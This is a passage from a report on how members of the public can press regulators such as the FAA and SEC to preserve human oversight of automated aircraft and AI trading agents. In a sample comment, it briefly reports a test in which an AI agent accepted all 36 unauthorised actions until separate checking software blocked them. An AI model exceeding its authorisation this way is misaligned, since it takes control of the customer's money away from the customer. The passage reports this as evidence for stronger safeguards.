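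Regulation spread some of the most important safety inventions. After the TWA crash of 1974, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Congress required collision-avoidance systems after an airliner and a small plane collided over Los Angeles in 1986. Engineers invented both, but without the requirements, an airline that saw little benefit for itself might have waited years to buy them. After a crew ran out of fuel over Portland in 1978 while dealing with a landing-gear problem, the NTSB recommended teaching captains to listen to their crews and teaching junior pilots to speak up.

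Differences between countries also suggest that oversight matters. In Barnett's figures for 2018 to 2022, passengers in the most dangerous group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die per flight as those in the safest group, though airlines in both often fly the same types of aircraft. Poorer countries also have worse airports and less money for training, so oversight can't explain the whole gap. It probably explains a substantial share, mainly because regulators made every airline adopt what investigators had learned from one airline's accident.

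## How a member of the public can press a regulator

Regulators rarely have to do what a member of the public asks, but the law sometimes requires them to consider a request and, in a few situations, to answer it. The routes below are listed roughly from least to most work. A request sent to the wrong body will fail whichever route is used.

### Who can make the decision

| Desired change | Who can make it |
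|---|---|
| An optional cap on agents' orders at one broker | The broker |
| A compulsory cap at every US broker | The SEC, or FINRA with the SEC's approval |
| A ban on single-pilot airliners that the FAA cannot lift | Congress |
| A worldwide minimum of two pilots | Governments, through ICAO |
| A new duty in MiFID II itself | The European Parliament and EU governments, on a proposal from the Commission |

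Starting with the company is often quickest, because a broker can add a cap to its app without waiting for a rule. A US agency can act only within the powers Congress has given it. ICAO answers to governments, so someone who wants a worldwide standard has to persuade their own aviation authority or transport ministry to propose it.

### Letters through elected representatives

Anyone can write to their representative, and a letter that suggests one precise question for the regulator is easier to pass on than a general complaint. The regulator may still not reply. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a blog post, points out that a letter from members of Congress is a request, not a subpoena. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked 13 questions about AI agents, which appear to have had no public answer. The signatories were all in the minority party, which limits their power to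 insist on a reply.

Legislators sometimes ask for evidence themselves. The public-interest group Better Markets answered one such request, about AI in finance, in its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026).

### Comments on proposed rules

The Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law, generally makes US agencies publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and explain the final version. It opens this process to all "interested persons" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The FAA's own rulemaking procedure, *14 CFR Part 11*, lets anyone comment and commits the agency to respond in the final rule to significant issues they raise. The process can take a long time. The FAA proposed its drone rule, Part 108, more than 15 months ago and still has not finished it.

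A comment must include the docket or file number. The FAA also requires a name and mailing address. It considers late comments only if they won't significantly delay the rule, and anyone who wants more time to comment must ask at least ten days before the deadline.

Copying a form letter achieves little because it adds no new argument. The FAA may reject repetitious comments, and the SEC posts only the first of any near-identical comments, with a running total, according to its *How to Submit a Comment*.

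A single comment has the most influence on a *direct final rule*, which the FAA uses when it expects no objections. If someone explains why the rule would be inappropriate or ineffective, the FAA has to withdraw it or follow another lawful procedure rather than let it take effect as planned.

The public can sometimes also comment on the automation of a particular aircraft. The FAA normally publishes its proposed special conditions for novel designs and invites comments. EASA does the same but may allow only three weeks, as it did for a special condition about primary flight data that was open for comment from 23 March to 13 April 2026.

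The public comment route fails if the agency never proposes a rule. The APA exempts guidance, emergencies and an agency's own management and contracts from the comment requirement, so the public normally gets no comment period on software such as SMART that the FAA buys for its staff. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) accused the SEC of avoiding public comment by relying on staff statements. They also complained that it had withdrawn fourteen proposals in June 2025, including the one on predictive analytics.

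### What makes a comment count

An agency can note that a thousand people oppose a rule and adopt it anyway. It is harder to ignore a specific point that, if correct, would be a reason to change the rule. A useful comment therefore does four things:

- **It cites the text at issue**, by section or page, so that staff know which words to reconsider.
- **It supplies evidence**, such as test results, costs or a first-hand account, and identifies the source.
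- **It proposes wording** that the agency could adopt.
- **It raises a point the agency must answer**, such as a gap in the rule or a cheaper alternative.

The SEC has no open proposal on customers' AI agents, but it accepts comments on petitions. One petition, file 4-916, asks it to ban the commercial sale of algorithms that place trades through software connections. The comment below suggests a narrower rule.

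> **File No. 4-916: a limit on orders from customers' AI agents**
>
> I use an AI agent to trade in a retail brokerage account. The Commission should require a limit on the orders that trading algorithms can place, rather than ban their sale. Rule 15c3-5(c)(1)(ii) makes brokers with direct market access reject orders of abnormal price or size, but it may not cover a retail broker that sends its customers' orders to another firm. Even where it applies, a $20,000 order can look normal to the broker and still be most of a customer's savings. Warnings are not enough. In 2022 a Citigroup trader overrode more than 600 warnings at once, while hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the same mistaken basket. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which an AI agent with direct access accepted all 36 unauthorised actions. When separate software checked each proposal, it blocked every unauthorised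 action and still approved all eight legitimate requests. FINRA's *GenAI* guidance already suggests that firms consider ways to restrict what agents do. I propose this text: "A broker or dealer that accepts orders from a retail customer's automated agent shall reject any such order above a dollar limit, or any that would take the agent's trading that day above a second limit. The customer may lower either limit immediately. An increase takes effect 24 hours after the customer requests it. The agent may not request or approve an increase." If existing rules already require this, please identify them. If the Commission prefers disclosure, please explain how a warning would stop an order while the customer is asleep.

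The 24-hour delay matters most, because it stops a customer from raising the limit in a panic or at the agent's suggestion. The daily limit stops the agent from splitting one large order into many small ones. Brokers might object that these limits could prevent an agent from selling in a crash. The proposed text partly addresses this by covering only the agent's orders, so the customer could still sell by hand.

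The SEC does not have to answer comments on a petition unless it proposes a rule. The commenter should therefore keep the text and resubmit it if the SEC opens a rulemaking on AI agents.

### Requests for information

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. The agency should normally decide within 20 working days, though complicated requests often take much longer. FINRA is a private body, so the Act does not cover it.

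One request to Britain's FCA worked well because it was specific. In its August 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA wrote that it "carried out a data request" and used attestations "where appropriate". An attestation is a formal statement, usually from a senior manager, that a firm has done or will do something. The requester quoted these sentences to the FCA and asked for the details.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) disclosed the questionnaire used in the review and said that two firms had to give attestations. Other firms can use the questionnaire to check their own controls, and outsiders can see what the FCA did and did not ask. The number of attestations roughly indicates how many firms needed formal follow-up, though the FCA also gave individual feedback to all ten firms.

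The person also asked for any meeting minutes or data requests since the review, because the FCA had promised to keep assessing firms' controls. The FCA held none. That means little in September 2025, only weeks after the review came out, but the answer to the same question would tell us more a year or two later.

Requests often fail when the records contain companies' secrets. Flyers Rights, a passenger group, asked the FAA for the technical documents behind its decision to let the 737 MAX fly again. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold much of them because Boeing had supplied the material in confidence. US law also lets regulators withhold their examination reports on financial firms. Asking for a blank questionnaire, a total or a policy avoids much of this problem.

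### Safety reports and whistleblowing

Anyone can report a suspected violation to the FAA or the SEC. Employees usually have the best evidence, but they also risk the most by reporting. US law forbids airlines and aircraft manufacturers from punishing staff who report safety violations. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor. Pilots and controllers can also use NASA's confidential reporting system.

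The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. The strongest protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC in writing, so it may not cover someone who tells only their manager.

EU law generally requires authorities to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. British law protects workers who make qualifying disclosures to the FCA or the CAA, but neither regulator pays rewards as large as those in the United States. In all these systems, whistleblowers may learn little about the investigation and may wait years for compensation if they lose their jobs.

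### Petitions for a new rule

The APA also gives people the right to ask an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. This is the main formal route when no proposal is open.

Any person may petition the SEC for a rule under Rule 192 (*17 CFR 201.192*). The petition must give the text or substance of the proposed rule and state the petitioner's interest and reasons. The SEC must acknowledge the petition in writing, send it to the appropriate staff and notify the petitioner of any action. The CFTC's *Procedures For Petitions For Rulemaking* provides a similar process for futures rules.

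*Petitioning the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2012), a legal commentary, criticizes Rule 192 for not requiring the SEC to act, to act promptly or to explain a refusal. But the Administrative Procedure Act does require agencies to respond "within a reasonable time" and generally to give brief reasons for a denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking*. The Act sets no number of days. The crypto exchange Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023, after Coinbase had gone to court over the delay.

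A petition to the FAA must include the proposed wording, its purpose, why it would be in the public interest, and supporting facts and data. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* warns that the agency may close an incomplete petition without further notice.

If the FAA agrees that a petition justifies action, it must publish a proposal, or an earlier notice asking for views, within six months. It has no such deadline for refusing. It can also dismiss a petition that may have merit if the problem isn't urgent or the agency lacks the resources, and keep the arguments in a database for later. If it has already proposed a rule on the subject, it treats the petition as a comment. It would probably treat a petition about how many drones one person may supervise as a comment on the proposed Part 108.

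File 4-916 shows how easy it is to petition the SEC and how much more a petitioner could do. Achiaw, an individual, wrote a few lines arguing that many people running the same algorithm could move a market together. The concern is reasonable, but the petition has no draft rule or data. Wang and Saxena's later simulation of AI agents selling together would now give the argument some support. The SEC received more than 40 petitions between January and early October 2026, so staff have many others to consider.

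### Lawsuits

A lawsuit is the most expensive option and usually achieves less than people expect. To sue a US agency in federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and the court could remedy. General worry about an AI-driven crash would not normally be enough. A customer who lost money when an agent placed a huge order has a clear injury, but would still have to show that it was caused by something the SEC did or failed to do. An organisation can sue on behalf of a member who has standing.

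Challenges to FAA orders and many SEC rules must be filed in an appeals court within 60 days. Judges defer heavily to an agency's refusal to write a rule, and even more to its decision not to pursue a particular firm. In January 2025 an appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused Coinbase's petition for a rule. The court ordered the SEC to explain itself better but declined to order it to write a rule.

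### European and British routes

EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* describes public consultations, which anyone can respond to through an online comment tool, and focused consultations, which go only to governments, experts and other affected parties. ESMA normally consults on draft technical standards and guidelines and publishes a summary of the responses with its final report.

The FCA has a clearer duty to reply. *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) states that when the FCA makes rules, it must publish an account of the responses and how it dealt with them. The FCA can also move quickly. According to its *Quarterly consultation paper No. 51* (2026), a consultation on mostly minor changes opened on 6 March, closed for most topics on 13 April and led to final rules on 30 June.

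| Route | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Citizens and residents can petition the European Parliament on EU matters that affect them directly. It can question the Commission but can't order a change. | Parliament's website takes petitions. The government responds at 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. |
| Information request | EASA and ESMA should normally reply within 15 working days. | The FCA and CAA should normally reply within 20 working days. |
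| Complaint about the regulator | The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU bodies, usually after a complaint to the body itself. Its recommendations are not binding. | The FCA handles complaints first, then an independent complaints commissioner. Neither can use the process to change a rule. |
| Lawsuit | An individual usually has two months and must show that the decision concerns them directly and, in most cases, individually. | The claimant needs a "sufficient interest" and the court's permission, and must act promptly, within three months at most. |

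An ombudsman is more useful for complaining that EASA ignored a letter or withheld a document than for complaining that its rule on AI is too weak.

### What is open in December 2026

The SEC's *Submit Public Comments* page listed nothing on AI trading agents at the end of November. The main dockets on the subjects covered here had the following status.

| Docket | Status |
|---|---|
| SEC: restructuring the Consolidated Audit Trail | Open until 25 January 2027 |
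| SEC: exemption for trading tokenised shares, which exist as entries on a blockchain | Open, with no closing date |
| SEC petitions 4-916 (ban on selling trading algorithms), 4-921 (registration of AI systems) and 4-943 (showing investors the price bands) | The SEC accepts comments on petitions and lists no closing dates |
| FAA: Part 108 on drones | Comments closed; final rule under White House review |
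| EASA: AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 | Closed on 10 March 2026; no confirmed date for the second proposal |
| FCA: equity market transparency | Closed on 16 October 2026 |
| FINRA: guidance on getting customers the best price | Closed on 25 September 2026 |

The audit-trail docket is the best opening for someone concerned about AI agents. They could submit a comment asking the SEC to make brokers mark orders from customers' AI agents, so that investigators could find those orders after a market crash. For Part 108, outsiders can still request a meeting with the White House office reviewing the rule until the review ends.

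## Whether public pressure preserves human oversight

People who comment on a rule or write to Congress hope that regulators will keep humans in control where they otherwise might not. The case for public pressure rests on three claims. Regulators hear mostly from the firms they regulate, which can save money by having fewer people supervise. When oversight is too weak, much of the harm falls on passengers, customers and other investors. And safeguards are hard to restore once companies have designed their products and budgets without them. If all three are true, regulators will tend to give up too much oversight too early unless people outside the industry object.

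The argument also needs regulators to change course when outsiders object, and none of the three claims establishes that.

### Who regulators hear from

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses wrote 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In a study of limits on toxic air pollution, the shares were 81% and 4%.

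Private meetings can be even more lopsided. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, examined the early work on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. In the 15 months before regulators published a proposal, financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the logged meetings about the rule. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, while everyone who might have argued the other side, including unions, campaign groups and the senators who wrote the provision, had 31 in total.

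Regulators received about 8,000 letters, but 7,316 of them were nearly identical form letters. The other letters from private citizens averaged 86 words, and most expressed anger at the banks without suggesting how to interpret the rule. The longest industry letter was 19,500 words. Krawiec measured each side's effort rather than its influence.

The pattern was similar when the SEC proposed a rule on brokers' use of AI in 2023. The SEC's *Comments on Conflicts of Interest* file lists 24 meetings in the last three months of that year. Most were with financial firms, their trade groups or their lawyers, and one was with the consumer group Public Citizen.

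However, the firms that dominate the meetings don't necessarily supply the best evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Regulators also use information that doesn't depend on citations, such as a firm's description of how its own systems work. The study also excluded short attachments, most of them from individuals. Still, the results suggest that well-prepared outsiders can compete with firms on evidence.

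The claim about who regulators hear from also fits finance better than aviation. Pilots have well-funded unions with technical staff, and their associations took part in EASA's study of reduced crews. Customers who let AI agents trade for them have no comparable organisation.

### Who is harmed, and what regulators can undo

Knight Capital bore most of the cost of its runaway orders, and a firm that stands to lose its own money already has a strong reason to supervise its software, whatever the public demands. The passengers on the two 737 MAX flights had no control over the risk they ran, and Citigroup's mistaken sale moved share prices for investors with no connection to the bank. The claim that failures harm outsiders is therefore strongest for passengers and weakest for a trading firm that loses its own money.

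Pilots on board share the passengers' danger, which gives them a personal reason to insist on good equipment and a competent colleague. Someone who supervises drones or air taxis from the ground lacks that incentive, so regulators would need to rely more on testing and inspection.

Regulators sometimes restore lost safeguards. The SEC ended "naked" market access after some brokers had built a business on it. The FAA ended its single-pilot exemptions for certain business jets, though it may still find another way to allow such flights.

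But restoring a safeguard gets harder once a product depends on its absence. When the deadline for modern crew alerts approached in 2022, Boeing had already designed its remaining MAX versions without them, and Congress exempted those versions. An airline that stopped hiring second pilots would probably need years to recruit and train them again. In *Working-Class Americans Elected President Trump*, Schiffrin (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in brokerage. He writes that regulators held back from social media for fear of stifling innovation, until its influence had grown beyond their control. Schiffrin works for Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules. His comparison is only an analogy, but it fits the MAX, where a requirement would have cost far less to meet before Boeing had settled the design.

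### Whether comments change rules

Yackee and Yackee found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. This result should worry campaigners most, although the data are more than 20 years old.

More recent research is a little more encouraging. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used AI models to match them with changes in the rules. When a comment dealt with a provision the agency later changed, the agency adopted the comment's wording 11% of the time and paraphrased it another 12%. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. These percentages leave out the many comments on provisions that stayed the same, so the average comment has a much smaller chance of success.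 An agency may also have planned a change before anyone suggested it.

Agencies often reply to public comments without changing the rule. In a study of 854 federal rules, Love found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response. Agencies need a record that will survive a lawsuit, so they have a reason to discuss comments they intend to reject.

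Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, looked at individual requirements in 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five people had commented on, compared with 51.5% of the others. But this gap may arise because controversial rules attract more comments and need more rewriting. When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Opposition didn't clearly produce more revisions than support did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that agencies tally comments for and against.

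Form letters are especially ineffective. Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules. According to *Policy Influence*, a study by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, they found that the agency was less likely to mention form letters than detailed comments, and that its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments more closely.

Judge-Lord argues that this comparison misses the purpose of form letters. The same environmental group may send a legal analysis from its lawyers and thousands of short letters from its members, and the letters are meant to show that the analysis has support. He therefore judged whole coalitions by whether they got the rule they wanted. He found little evidence that public campaigns helped directly. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when a group ran a campaign, and coalitions with more congressional support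 did better. However, those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

Much of this research concerns the EPA, whose rules and opponents differ from those of the FAA and SEC. Still, the studies agree that the number of people applying pressure rarely sways an agency, while a detailed argument or help from Congress sometimes does.

### When AI writes the comments

AI can help people without a lawyer write a detailed comment on a federal proposal, but it may change their argument. Spangher and colleagues had several language models, the newest of them GPT-5, comment on 558 past federal proposals. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made. Most models agreed with government commenters most often and labour unions least often. Telling the models to write as a particular kind of commenter did not solve the problem.

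The models also wrote much milder comments than people did. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for human commenters, and argued from experience in 0.8%, compared with 5.8%. An AI-drafted comment could therefore leave out a pilot's or controller's account of what happened at work, which nobody else could supply. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one should check that the draft still includes their original objection.

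AI also makes it cheaper to send comments in other people's names. In June 2025 the air regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 messages opposing them. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software company, to deliver the messages, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. Government Technology reports that the regulator's cybersecurity staff contacted a few of the supposed senders to check whether they had agreed to write. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people to get the messages. It is unclear whether the messages changed any votes, but one switched vote would have produced a tie.

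*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group similar comments. Agencies would count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as separate pieces of evidence, and flag near-duplicates that one organisation had generated. This would work fairly well for real campaigns, because agencies already give little weight to copies.

### Five campaigns compared

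| Campaign | Who pressed, and by which route | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pilot cargo research, 2018 | Pilots' unions, through Congress and advertising | Congress dropped the research clause | Congress wanted to pass a much larger bill |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Victims' families, through Congress | The 2020 certification Act | Two crashes, a worldwide grounding and a House investigation |
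| Colgan Air, 2009–13 | Victims' families, through Congress | More flying hours and better training for airline pilots | The accident investigation and support from unions |
| Share-trading proposals, 2022–25 | Individual investors, through comments to the SEC | The SEC adopted two proposals and withdrew two | Industry opposition and a change of president |
| Predictive analytics, 2023–25 | Consumer groups, through comments and meetings | The SEC withdrew the proposal | The same, plus a very broad draft |

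In 2018 a House committee added Section 744 to a bill renewing the FAA's powers. The section would have created a research programme for cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from computers and remote piloting, according to Air Cargo News' *US pilots welcome FAA Reauthorization but reiterate concerns over single-pilot cargo aircraft*. The Air Line Pilots Association lobbied against it, but the House passed the bill with the section in April and did not allow a vote on a bipartisan amendment to remove it.

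ALPA counted 81,330 letters to Congress on the subject, including more than 5,000 messages in one 48-hour period, and paid for advertisements in *The Washington Post*. The final law, in October, left out the single-pilot study. Another pilots' group said senators knew the bill could not pass with the study in it, according to Air Cargo News' *Single pilot study fails to take-off in FAA's Reauthorization Bill* (2018).

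This is probably the clearest success of the five, because no recent disaster had forced Congress to act. But the accounts of why it happened come from the pilots' groups, which wanted their members to see them win. The bill would have renewed the FAA's powers for five years, after six short extensions, so negotiators had good reason to give up a minor clause. The pilots also stopped only a research programme, and the rule requiring two pilots would have stayed in force either way.

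Relatives of people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes brought photographs of the dead to congressional hearings and met lawmakers and FAA officials. They probably helped keep Congress interested during the 21 months between the second crash and the 2020 Act. Given the scale of the disaster, Congress would very likely have passed some law without them. Two years later, Congress granted an exemption from the Act's crew-alerting requirement despite the families' opposition, with extra safety conditions.

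Fifty people died when a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo in February 2009. Their families lobbied Congress for stricter standards, and a law followed in August 2010. It raised the flying experience generally required of airline first officers from about 250 hours to 1,500, with lower minimums for some military pilots and aviation graduates. The law also led to the FAA's 2013 rule on monitoring and stall training.

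The families and the unions have since helped defend the hours requirement. ALPA's members sent 29,729 letters about it in 2017 and 2018, when a Senate committee wanted to allow easier ways to qualify, and Congress left the rule unchanged.

In December 2022 the SEC proposed several changes to share trading. One, the Order Competition Rule, would have required auctions for many small investors' orders before a trading firm could fill them. Commenters in the SEC's *Order Competition Rule* file include an aerospace machinist and several people who signed as retail investors. In 2024 the SEC adopted two less contentious changes, on the size of price steps and on reports about how well firms carry out orders. In June 2025 it withdrew the auction rule and a proposed rule on getting customers the best price. These proposals dealt with prices, not human control, so they show something about small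 investors' influence but little about oversight.

**Predictive analytics.** The SEC's July 2023 proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to find conflicts of interest in the technology they used to influence investors, and to remove or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Consumer groups supported the rule and most of the industry opposed it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. Trade groups used the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* to ask the SEC to withdraw it. The public hardly took part; the SEC's file records two form letters, with 6 and 34 copies.

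Sherman and Foster (2024), in *SEC Predictive Data Analytics Proposed Rule*, supported the draft rule's aim but pointed out that its definition of technology could include an Excel spreadsheet. They also worried that firms would withdraw useful tools, such as prompts to save more for retirement, because the rule didn't explain how to neutralise a conflict of interest that might benefit the customer. A narrower draft might have attracted more support and been easier to finish before the 2024 election.

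The election probably decided the outcome. President Trump paused pending federal rules in January 2025, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, and the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others that June. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Execution* (2025), the agency will have to publish a new proposal before it can act on any of these subjects.

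The three campaigns that went through Congress did better than the two that relied mainly on comments to the SEC, which fits Judge-Lord's findings. But these are five well-known cases, not a random sample, and two of the successes followed fatal crashes. Going through Congress isn't enough by itself. In 2026 the FAA expanded SMART despite lawmakers' letters, and the SEC has not publicly answered the letter about AI trading agents. Most or all of the lawmakers behind those letters were Democrats, while the 2018 amendment against single-pilot research had sponsors from both parties.

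### What people say they want

Surveys give only a rough idea of what the public would ask for. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people, run and funded by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. The question was about flights with no pilot, so the answers reveal little about attitudes to flying with one. Pilots' unions have commissioned polls that found strong support for two pilots, but the unions had an interest in the result. In a fairer survey, passengers would first learn what the second pilot does, what the replacement technology can do and how much fares might fall.

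There is even less evidence about finance. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation reported in January 2024 that only about 5% of US adults used AI for information when making financial decisions. Brokers did not yet let customers connect AI agents, so we can't infer from this figure which controls today's customers want. Fewer than 1% of Robinhood's customers appear to have opened agent accounts, but the rest may never have considered it.

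EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News. About two-thirds had reservations, and respondents rejected one use outright. They worried about AI's limits, accountability and the loss of skills. A majority wanted strong regulation by EASA and national authorities. EASA, which ran the survey, would do much of that regulating, and respondents may worry about their jobs as well as safety. Still, their concern about losing skills matches the evidence from pilots who rarely fly by hand.

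### Objections to public pressure

The public includes pilots, controllers, programmers and customers who have watched a system fail, and Spangher and colleagues classed nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical. Most people who wrote letters about the Volcker Rule, however, showed little sign of understanding what it would restrict, which supports critics who say the public doesn't know enough to help. People without technical knowledge can still judge who should bear a loss, or whether a cheaper ticket is worth a small extra risk. Engineers can estimate the risk, but their expertise doesn't give them a better claim to decide whether other people should accept it.

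A more serious problem is that organised groups can use public concern for their own ends. ALPA says airlines want to weaken the hours requirement to hold down pilots' pay, but a critic could equally say the union defends it to keep pay high. ALPA also counted it as a win that the 2018 law did not move towards cockpit video cameras, which the NTSB had made a priority. The union feared that video would encourage people to judge a crew before a proper investigation. Even so, it was opposing a tool for understanding human error while campaigning for human control elsewhere in the same bill.

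Campaigners should say who is paying for their campaigns, and regulators should look for independent evidence on the points where a group stands to gain. A group with an interest in the outcome can still be right, as EASA's study of reduced crews showed.

Pressure after a disaster can also produce a poorly targeted rule. The best-known result of the Colgan Air families' campaign was the 1,500-hour requirement, but it would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit, since both had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed. ALPA pointed out in 2018 that no airline passenger had died because of poor pilot training since the rule took effect. However, new stall and monitoring training began in the same period and addressed the crew's mistakes more directly. The hours requirement may still have helped, but how much can't be determined from this record.

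Waiting for a calmer moment isn't obviously better, since the FAA didn't act on its own data about close encounters between aircraft near Washington until after the fatal collision there. The Colgan families' campaign produced useful rules where Congress followed the investigators' findings. Campaigners who already have a specific, well-supported proposal when an accident happens are less likely to end up with a rule that merely sounds tough.

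Green makes the most important objection here, which is that a regulator or company can satisfy a demand for "a human in the loop" by putting someone with no real control in front of a screen, and the campaign would appear to have won. This is a good argument against the slogan, but it doesn't apply to a demand that specifies what the person must be able to do.

### Demands worth making

Regulators are most likely to grant requests for clarification. Shapiro found in *When Will They Listen?* that comments asking only for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, much more often than comments on substance. Agencies may agree to these requests because they are easy to grant, but a clarification can still matter a great deal. The lawmakers made this kind of request when they asked whether a broker's duties shrink if a customer uses an outside AI agent.

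Requests for evidence are also worth making, because a regulator can grant them without rejecting the technology. The FAA could publish how often traffic managers reject SMART's recommendations, and drone companies could publish the results of tests in which many drones need help at once. Outsiders could then judge the human role from this evidence and make their next comments more specific.

People who want to keep an existing safeguard should ask the regulator to keep it until a replacement has passed a stated test. "Two pilots until a manufacturer shows, in trials with ordinary crews, that its system is at least as safe" is easier to defend than "two pilots forever". It keeps the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, as aviation already does, and gives manufacturers a way to meet it. It also answers the suspicion that pilots care only about their jobs.

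When campaigners make demands about a new system, they should specify the human overseer's powers and what happens if that person doesn't respond. They might ask for drones that land by themselves when a coordinator doesn't respond, or for a spending limit that an AI agent can't raise. Demands that a person approve every order or that an AI explain every decision are much less useful, because neither ensures a real check.

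Krawiec cites research suggesting that agencies do most of their work before they publish a proposal, and the Volcker Rule logs show that banks contacted them before that point. EASA has not yet published its second AI proposal, so a letter now could still influence the first draft. It would probably carry more weight if passengers' groups and safety researchers signed it alongside the pilots. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that US agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations.
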